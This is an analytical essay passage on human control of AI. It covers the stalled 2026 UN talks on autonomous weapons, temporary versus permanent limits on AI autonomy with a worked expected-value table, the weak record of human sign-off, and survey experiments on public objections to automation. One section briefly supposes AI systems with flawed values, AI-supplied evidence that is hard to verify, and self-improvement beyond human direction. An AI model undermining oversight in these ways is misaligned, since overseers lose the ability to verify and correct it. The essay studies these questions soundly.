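
A treaty could bind every supplier and army in the countries that joined it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

In November 2026 a majority of the states at the convention's review conference wanted to start negotiating binding rules, but they failed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter that favours a treaty, reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The legal news service Jurist reports that a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

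| Who | What they wanted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, with majority support | A binding protocol | Nobody designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Binding rules | People must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force |
| Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group | A binding treaty, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people | Delay puts civilians and humanity at risk |
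| Russia | No mandate to negotiate | Existing law already covers these weapons, and states have defence interests to protect |
| United States | Voluntary norms | Opposed immediate treaty prohibitions |

The majority's reason is institutional, because it describes a gap that a new law could fill. Russia denies that the gap exists. Neither reason settles whether a machine that followed the law perfectly should be allowed to choose its own targets.

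Support for "meaningful human control" of weapons could rest on an in-practice or an in-principle objection. One government may want it because people catch machines' mistakes, and another because it believes only a person should decide to kill. The term's vagueness helps build a coalition, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But if an army shows that its weapon makes fewer mistakes than its soldiers, only the first government will lose its reason for the rule.

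The dispute over wording therefore matters. Løvold describes drafts that would mainly have clarified or codified existing law and added new rules only where necessary. A perfect weapon would comply with existing law, so a treaty that only restated that law would restrict weapons less as they improved. A ban on machines that target people would restrict even perfect weapons. By half past three on the last morning, the negotiators had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions" from the proposal, after Russia reportedly objected to both terms.

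Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty made outside the convention could avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

### Human control for now or for always

The choice between a temporary and a permanent limit also arises for advanced AI in general. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Anthropic wants Claude generally to put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because today's models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This is mainly a verification objection, because Claude might have excellent values but people can't yet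 confirm it. The priority on safety should therefore weaken as people get better at checking.

Others do not mention the present phase. In September Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training. In a November speech, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must *always* keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

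A simple calculation shows why someone might prefer either a temporary or a permanent limit. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of being flawed. Giving it lasting independence would bring a benefit of 1 unit a year for a century if it is sound, and a single loss of 1,000 units if it is flawed. Ten years of testing would clear every sound system and catch 98% of flawed ones.

| Policy | Expected value to everyone | Expected value to a company that gets all the benefit and bears a tenth of the loss |
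|---|---|---|
| Never release it from human control | 0 | 0 |
| Release it now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90 |
| Test for ten years, then release it if it passes | 0.95 × 90 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 84.5 | 0.95 × 90 − 0.001 × 100 = 85.4 |

For society as a whole, the temporary limit is best. A permanent one gives up 84.5 units, which might represent diseases that go uncured because people insist on directing all the research. But the company does better by releasing the system immediately. If it also decides when the "current phase" has ended, it will be tempted to declare it over too early, especially if a competitor is about to release its own system. This is the main worry about temporary reasons, and it applies even to a company that is sincere when it announces the limit. An outside body that ran the tests and made the decision would reduce the danger.

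The case for permanence gets stronger as the possible loss grows. If a flawed system would cause a loss of 100,000 units instead of 1,000, even the careful policy has an expected value of −14.5, because one system in a thousand would be flawed and still pass. People should keep control in that case unless the tests improve. So "always" can be a cautious response to errors that nobody could undo, rather than an in-principle objection. Burnham's warning about self-improvement fits that reading.

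A permanent rule is also easier to defend under pressure. Once people accept that control should end when the evidence is good enough, they can cite every impressive result as a reason to end it. Some of the evidence may come from the AI systems, and people may find it increasingly hard to assess. A permanent rule avoids that argument, though a future government could still repeal it.

Some people would want to keep control even if they knew the system was sound, because they think humanity should govern itself. Using the table's figures, they would choose permanent control only if they valued self-government at more than 84.5 units.

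The effect of a permanent rule also depends on what humans must control. A rule that every person must be able to override every machine would forbid Moor's imaginary cars, but one that only required people to be able, collectively, to change the rules machines follow or switch the machines off would allow them. The second version could last indefinitely with much smaller drawbacks, because it lets people delegate individual decisions while keeping the power to take them back.

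### Whether human sign-off reduces errors

Many official limits require human sign-off, meaning that a person must approve an AI's decision before it takes effect. This looks like a compromise that should satisfy both people who want errors caught and people who think a human should decide.

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often fail to improve the results. He thought the policies could also do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and let agencies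 and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

Some arithmetic explains why it is so hard to improve on a good system. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, k the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of *correct* decisions that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the error rate is

e(1 − k) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if ek is greater than (1 − e)f, which gives the condition

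k/f > (1 − e)/e

| System's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn a wrong decision than a right one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

The imaginary reviewer of disability claims in the section on judging doubled the number of errors because her ratio was 9 and she needed 19. As a system improves, fewer reviewers are accurate enough to reduce its errors. Sign-off that exists to catch mistakes is therefore temporary, even if the law that requires it has no end date.

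A limit should last longer where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose an officer can only veto attacks that a weapon proposes, and 5% of its proposals are wrongful. If a wrongful attack and a wrongly cancelled one are equally bad, her vetoes do more good than harm only if she is more than 19 times as likely to veto a wrongful attack as a justified one. If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad, the required ratio falls to 1.9.

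It is uncertain whether real officers would do that well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. The researchers then usually gave them advice, said to come from either an AI system or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

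In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested.

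Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret as a measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer. The number of rounds they analysed also roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

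The study is mildly encouraging about training, though the cadets differed from the public in other ways too. It also tested sign-off under favourable conditions, because the cadets had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer approving a list of targets sees the machine's answer first. The study did not test whether people notice what a system has left out. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more mistakes by relying too much on a system when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This fits the earlier concern about complacent bank staff.

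People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

### Formal and real authority

Someone who thinks a person should make the decision may not care whether sign-off reduces errors, but she does need the person who signs to actually decide, and a signature doesn't guarantee that. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the person may have only formal authority while the AI system has real authority.

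The American army's Maven system, which combines data from many sources to identify targets, illustrates how officers could keep the authority to approve attacks but lose the time to check them. Kahn and colleagues report that a unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting operation in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If the larger team could spend eight hours of staff time on each target, a team with a hundredth of the staff and the same number of targets would have less than five minutes for each. An officer might still approve every attack, but in five minutes she could check very little of the system's output. She would also see only the targets the system had selected, and might never learn which ones it had left out.

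The company that trains a model has some real authority too. *Behavioural feasible set* calls this stacked delegation, in which an organization relies on a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The paper models how hard it is for the organization to change the system's recommendation. Let p be the probability that the system recommends its preferred option when nobody pushes it either way. To bring that probability down to one half, the organization's instructions have to move the system by at least

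−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

on a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The minimum is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when p is 99% and 2.76 when p is 99.9%. If the vendor's training doesn't let the system move that far, no prompt will reverse its advice. In the paper's experiments, one model became much harder to shift after this sort of training.

This helps explain the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's ban on two uses was a contract term, and Judge Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The ban therefore gave Anthropic formal authority but little real authority. Training can give Anthropic real authority without formal authority, because it can shape Claude's advice to a commander even though no contract gives the company a say in her decision. The appeals court's majority had a point when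 it said that Anthropic influences Claude through each new version, but every company that trains a model has this kind of influence, including those that accept "all lawful uses".

A government can make an officer's signature more meaningful by having her record her own judgement before she sees the machine's, showing her the options the machine rejected, and giving her enough time and information to refuse. Green suggests that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Such evidence could satisfy people who are worried about errors.

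Those who think a person must decide on each death will ask for more than an officer who catches mistakes, because she can do that very well without ever considering whether a particular man should die. To satisfy them, she would have to consider that for each target herself, however accurate the system was. An army that required this would lose much of the speed for which it bought the system.

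## What survey experiments show about the objections people hold

Someone who says that no machine should choose whom to kill may object in principle, or she may mainly fear that it would kill the wrong people. Researchers can try to tell these objections apart by putting the first sorting question to large numbers of people. They ask whether an AI system should make a decision, then tell people to suppose that it performs better than humans, and ask again. In some experiments, only one group gets this information, and the researchers compare its answers with those of another group. Anyone who drops her objection because of the information had an in-practice one, but someone who still objects doesn't necessarily have an in-principle one. She may be worried about something institutional, such as unemployment, or not believe that the system is better.

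Early evidence suggested that good outcomes do little to reduce people's objections to machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. In the first, people rated on a five-point scale how permissible it was for a human driver or a computer to make life-and-death decisions on the road. The human scored 4.33 and the computer 2.80. In later studies of medical and military decisions, people preferred a human even when they knew the decision had turned out well. The aversion shrank when the machine only gave advice or when the researchers made its greater expertise very obvious, but not when they described it as more able to feel.

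These studies measured whether people found a machine less acceptable than a human, not whether they would refuse to use it. One good outcome doesn't show that a machine is reliable, since a reckless surgeon's patient can also recover. The results are consistent with a moral drawback to delegating (c in the first section's model) that better performance could outweigh.

### Which jobs people would hand over

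In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating ten. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a set of seminar slides by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), participants read a standard description of a job and said whether today's AI should assist the workers or take over their core tasks. They then imagined an AI that did those tasks better than people and much more cheaply, and answered again.

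With today's AI, a majority supported automating 30% of the occupations. With the better and cheaper AI, the figure was 58%.

Participants also rated statements such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". The researchers averaged these ratings into a repugnance score from 1 to 7 and called a job morally repugnant to automate if its score was reliably above 4. About 12% of occupations met that standard.

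| Job | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Priests and other clergy | 5.91 |
| Nursery staff and others who look after children | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Administrative judges and hearing officers | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

Weizenbaum's two examples in 1976 were judges and psychiatrists, and close relatives of both are near the top.

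Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance and will fade as AI improves. They are probably right about the direction of change, but their two categories leave a lot out. If 58% of occupations have majority support and 12% are off limits, roughly 30% are neither. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the research, names nuclear reactor operators and bakers among the jobs that people hesitated to automate. Someone might object to automating a reactor operator's job because they doubt anyone could verify the machine's safety, and to automating baking because they worry about what would happen to the bakers. A survey that offers only "performance" and "principle" can't identify these verification and institutional objections.

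The second question also lowered the price, so some people may have changed their answer because of the savings. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, which makes the overall percentages more trustworthy than the result for any one job. If 45% of Americans supported automating a job, a random sample of 25 would still show a majority in favour about 31% of the time.

For some jobs, it isn't clear what people were supposed to imagine. An AI could outperform a file clerk by filing faster with fewer mistakes. But if a parishioner thinks a priest's main task is to share her grief as a fellow mortal, the idea of an AI doing that better than he does is close to a contradiction. She may reject the automated priest because she doesn't accept the question's premise that an AI could outperform a human one. The problem of fuzzy standards thus arises again, for exactly the jobs at the top of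 the list.

People were much happier with taking advice from AI than with delegating to it. The same article reports that 94% of respondents favoured using today's AI to help human workers, and nearly 96% favoured using the more advanced version this way.

### Why most opponents can stay put while most jobs change sides

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. Only 6% to 44% opposed a given use outright, but most of those opponents said they would not change their view even if the AI proved beneficial. Most also thought their judgement applied everywhere and showed "quantity insensitivity", which roughly means thinking that a little of something is as wrong as a lot. An earlier version of the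 paper found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses it covered, including legal AI.

The two studies count different things. Friis and Riley count occupations and record which side the majority is on. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues count people, and only those who already object. Suppose 100 people consider automating one job:

| | Today's AI | AI that outperforms people |
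|---|---|---|
| Support automation | 45 | 57 |
| Oppose it | 55 | 43 |

Twelve people have changed their minds, which is enough to turn a majority against using AI for the job into a majority in favor. But 43 of the 55 original opponents, or 78%, are still opposed. From the same 100 people, one researcher could report that people dropped their opposition once the AI improved, and another that most opponents could not be persuaded.

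The number of people who would never accept a use of AI also depends on how many oppose it to begin with. If just over half of opponents would never change their minds, they make up about 3% of everyone for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. A group that size would usually lose a vote, but it could organize a boycott or fill a public meeting.

The studies also ask different questions. Friis and Riley ask people for a fresh judgement about a better machine. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues ask people who have just said they are opposed to predict whether anything would change their minds, and few people like to describe their convictions as negotiable. Some who say nothing would change their minds might choose differently if they had to compare two specific options, one of which would kill more people.

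### What moves people on autonomous weapons

In a June 2022 experiment reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults to choose a drone for a United Nations attack on a suspected Boko Haram training camp in a Nigerian village. The options were a drone whose human pilot chose the target and an autonomous drone that chose for itself. Before choosing, different groups received different information about how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents.

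Only 7% of people given no information about the risks chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as changes in the odds (the number who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who didn't). Applying those changes to the 7% gives the approximate shares in the right-hand column.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Odds compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
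|---|---|---|
| No information | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times | About 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times (could be chance) | About 66% |

Much of the initial opposition was therefore about errors. In a separate survey, 300 people who read the scenario without risk figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the piloted one about 37%.

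But errors can't explain the second row. If people cared only about accuracy, equal risks would leave them indifferent and roughly half would choose each drone, but about 87% chose the human pilot. Most of them seem to have had a further, pro tanto reason to prefer a person, strong enough to break a tie but not to justify endangering more civilians.

About a third still chose the piloted drone when it was much more dangerous to civilians. If people's moral objections to delegating varied smoothly in strength, a large safety advantage should have persuaded many more people than a small one did. The respondents look more like two groups, one that switches for almost any improvement in safety and one that hardly responds to it. The second group may hold a nearly absolute principle, or may not have believed the figures.

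The experiment also tested whether the responsibility gap affected people's choices. One group was told that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful deaths. This made no clear difference to their choice, though perhaps the promise didn't reassure them. In another survey, 57% of respondents thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. When people in the group without risk figures explained their choice in their own words, only 8 of 216 mentioned responsibility. The responsibility gap, which philosophers have discussed since at least 2004, seems to have little influence on ordinary people's preferences.

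Concern for dignity had a weak effect on which drone people chose. A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the participants whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should kill humans, and whether a machine that executed prisoners would violate their dignity. People who scored higher on these questions had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but the link disappeared in the groups for whom that drone was safer. In the separate survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of dying, though 41% thought that being killed by the program was less ethical. Some clearly objected on principle without using the word "dignity", including one who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

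These answers contrast with what people tell pollsters. In a 2020 Ipsos survey that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, 66% of those who opposed autonomous weapons said that the weapons would "cross a moral line", and 42% were worried about malfunctions. These figures suggest that the opposition was mostly in-principle, but they don't establish it, because respondents could choose both reasons, and choosing "moral line" doesn't show whether someone would still hold to that line if more people would die as a result.

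The experiment also left out the possibility that autonomous weapons might start wars by accident or help a dictator stay in power. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, had criticized an earlier experiment for omitting unwanted side effects and moral concerns. It pointed out that in research on nuclear weapons, people's willingness to use them changed greatly once the questions mentioned civilian casualties. So the drone results show how people weigh one kind of error against their other concerns, but not how they would judge the weapons after hearing the whole debate.

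The main finding does not seem to be limited to Americans. In *Mind over Metal*, the same team and Anja Dahlmann repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Support was higher in China, and it didn't matter whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

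In-principle objections also seem to be narrow. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, without specifying how well the AI worked. In every country, people were least willing to accept fully autonomous killing. Those who thought it immoral for machines to make life-and-death decisions were more opposed to that use, but they weren't generally more opposed to military AI.

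Reasons unrelated to accuracy can also change people's minds. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them. A rival's weapons programme doesn't make a machine any better at recognizing civilians, but for the people who switched, the need to keep up outweighed whatever objection they had.

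### How much better the machine must be

The drone experiment offered only two sizes of improvement. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan to find the smallest improvement each person would accept. They intended to recruit about 1,500 Americans and ask each about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. For half, the AI would act alone, and for the other half, a human could authorize or override each decision.

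Each participant first chooses between humans and an AI that does equally well. The AI then improves by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and by up to 100% for those who still refuse it. The improvement at which a participant accepts the AI is their switching point. Each participant can have different switching points for performance, for equal treatment (or, with weapons, the protection of civilians) and for cost. Someone who rejects every improvement on every measure is a "never-switcher".

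Switching points would let us estimate the moral cost of delegating in the first section's model. Suppose people err 5% of the time, an error does 100 units of harm, and Maria accepts the AI once it makes 20% fewer errors than people do. The AI's error rate is then 4%, so her moral cost of delegating is about (5% − 4%) × 100, or 1 unit. If Tom accepts the AI only when it makes no errors, his moral cost is about 5 units.

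However, someone who would never switch to the AI isn't necessarily rejecting a perfect machine, because a 100% improvement in military success would only double it, whereas a 100% reduction in civilian deaths would leave none.

The plan also includes a test with real money. The researchers set aside $100 for a group that campaigns against the relevant use of AI, such as Stop Killer Robots. Each participant can leave the donation unchanged and keep a possible 75-cent bonus, or give up the bonus to double or cancel the donation. The researchers then carry out the choice of one participant, picked at random. This could identify people who say they object but wouldn't pay anything to act on their objection. It can't measure strong convictions, because even someone who cares only slightly would have good reason to give up 75 cents to add $100 to the donation.

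Chan and Kurtis planned to collect their data in May 2026 but had published no results by early December.

### Whether a professed principle is only a feeling

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people with strong moral objections to AI usually defended them in practical terms, and that a single underlying attitude best explained people's views across very different uses of AI. In a note reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), co-author Michael Inzlicht wrote that someone who offers three reasons to oppose AI, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, is probably feeling rather than thinking.

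This is a debunking argument, meant to weaken a belief by explaining where it came from rather than by showing that it is false. On this account, people first feel that using AI is wrong and then look for reasons. Because the feeling doesn't depend on those reasons, answering them won't remove it, and others needn't take the professed principle very seriously.

The first half is plausible. Dawes noticed that critics of statistical formulas also moved to a new objection whenever the old one failed. But there can be a good reason to object even when someone gives only bad ones. A man might refuse to let AI write his father's eulogy. He says it will get the facts wrong, and a friend points out that he can check them. He says it will sound generic, and the draft turns out to be excellent. He still refuses, and may be right to, because writing the eulogy is his last chance to work out what his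 father meant to him, even though he hasn't managed to give that reason.

An intuition is more likely to reflect a real reason if it varies with things that could matter morally, as the repugnance scores do. People object to automating the work of priests, therapists and judges, who care for others or pass judgement on them, but have little objection to automating the work of file clerks. A general distaste for new technology would not produce this pattern, since until recently people did all of these jobs.

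Some evidence does support the debunker, though. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people wanted to protect tended to pay more and to employ a disproportionate share of White workers and women. Part of what feels like a moral boundary may therefore be respect for high-status work. Status can't be the whole explanation, because childcare is badly paid and came second on the list.

A second reply concerns the finding that opponents ignore consequences. We should expect this from anyone who holds a principle, so it can't by itself be evidence that they haven't thought about it. For example, a person who thinks it wrong to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot shouldn't change her mind on learning that the conviction would also save money. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), the lead author, Oldemburgo de Mello, grants that refusing to weigh consequences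 could be reasonable and asks whether it is in the case of AI.

That reply defends principles in general, but not every principle that people report. Most philosophers who object to autonomous weapons think their reasons can be outweighed. Purves and colleagues, for instance, accept that sparing children counts in favour of a smart landmine. Someone who says that no benefit could justify AI-generated art is making a much stronger claim than these philosophers, about a much less serious matter, so she needs a better argument than theirs.

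The single underlying attitude helps to explain which people object to AI, but it doesn't show that they see no difference between one use and another. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports a survey of 587 American adults about 100 uses of AI. Five qualities predicted how acceptable a use seemed: its risks, its benefits, and whether it seemed dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. A person can be more suspicious of AI than her neighbour and still have sensible grounds for disliking automated hiring more than automated filing.

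The debunking argument is aimed at people who object from moral instinct, but not every objector does. In *Morally Opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) used survey experiments to distinguish four reactions to autonomous weapons. Some people judge the weapons by their military results, some judge them by their moral results, some react from moral instinct, and some distrust the technology.

If objections to AI are discredited because they stem from general attitudes toward it, support should be discredited for the same reason. In the nine-country survey, the belief that AI is generally beneficial was the best predictor of support for military AI. Someone who likes using a chatbot may approve of a targeting system without having thought much about targeting. People who saw greater risks in AI were also *more* supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they thought their country must not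 fall behind. Supporters and opponents can both have a feeling before they have reasons, but we still have to examine the reasons.

### From a hypothetical answer to a real choice

If 58% of people in a survey said they would accept an AI judge that was more accurate than a human one, that figure would not reliably predict how many would accept such a judge when one arrives.

People in an experiment know that the AI is better because a researcher has told them so. Outside the experiment, they would learn about an AI judge from disputed statistics, a company's advertisements and a news story about its worst mistake. Many would still object that they can't verify that the AI is better, an objection the experiment removed by assumption. They may also think that a good average doesn't apply to them. PsyPost's *People believe their moral traits are too distinct for AI to judge* (2023) describes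 research by Purcell and Bonnefon, who expect little demand for AI that scores people's morals, even if it becomes more accurate. The belief described in the title resembles the uniqueness neglect that patients show.

A stipulation can also lead respondents to assume things about an AI that the researchers didn't intend. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found that people expected an AI to behave more morally when it was described as highly intelligent. Respondents told that an AI outperforms human judges may likewise assume it is kinder or harder to corrupt. Their acceptance would then depend on qualities that the actual system might not have.

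People also find it easier to accept automation when it affects other people's jobs. Friis and Riley didn't ask whether participants would accept the automation of their own occupation, and Riley warns that people may become less comfortable "when it actually starts happening". People could also become more accepting. Those who object to a robot childminder in a survey might use one if the nursery closed and they had to go to work.

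What people want and what they do can differ for ordinary reasons. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over, and compared the answers with how people were using Anthropic's Claude chatbot in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use. Those occupations may be small, or their employers may not have allowed chatbots. Either way, the workers' wishes alone would not have been enough to predict behaviour.

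The best evidence that stated attitudes matter comes from following the same people over time. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days and gave them a task in which using AI could help them. Each additional standard deviation of earlier moral opposition was associated with 42% less AI use. That is a strong relationship, especially after the longer gap, and it is evidence that the objections were sincere.

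It also suggests that few of them were absolutists in practice. If each standard deviation reduces use by the same proportion, a person two standard deviations above the average would still use AI about a third as much as an average person (0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.34). But nobody's life or liberty was at stake in the task, and people often make exceptions to a principle when the stakes are low.

The follow-up tested whether general opposition to AI lasts, but not whether people who say "I would accept it if it were better" do accept it once it is better. Researchers could test that by asking people in a city without robotaxis what safety record would persuade them to ride in one, then seeing who rides once robotaxis with that record arrive.
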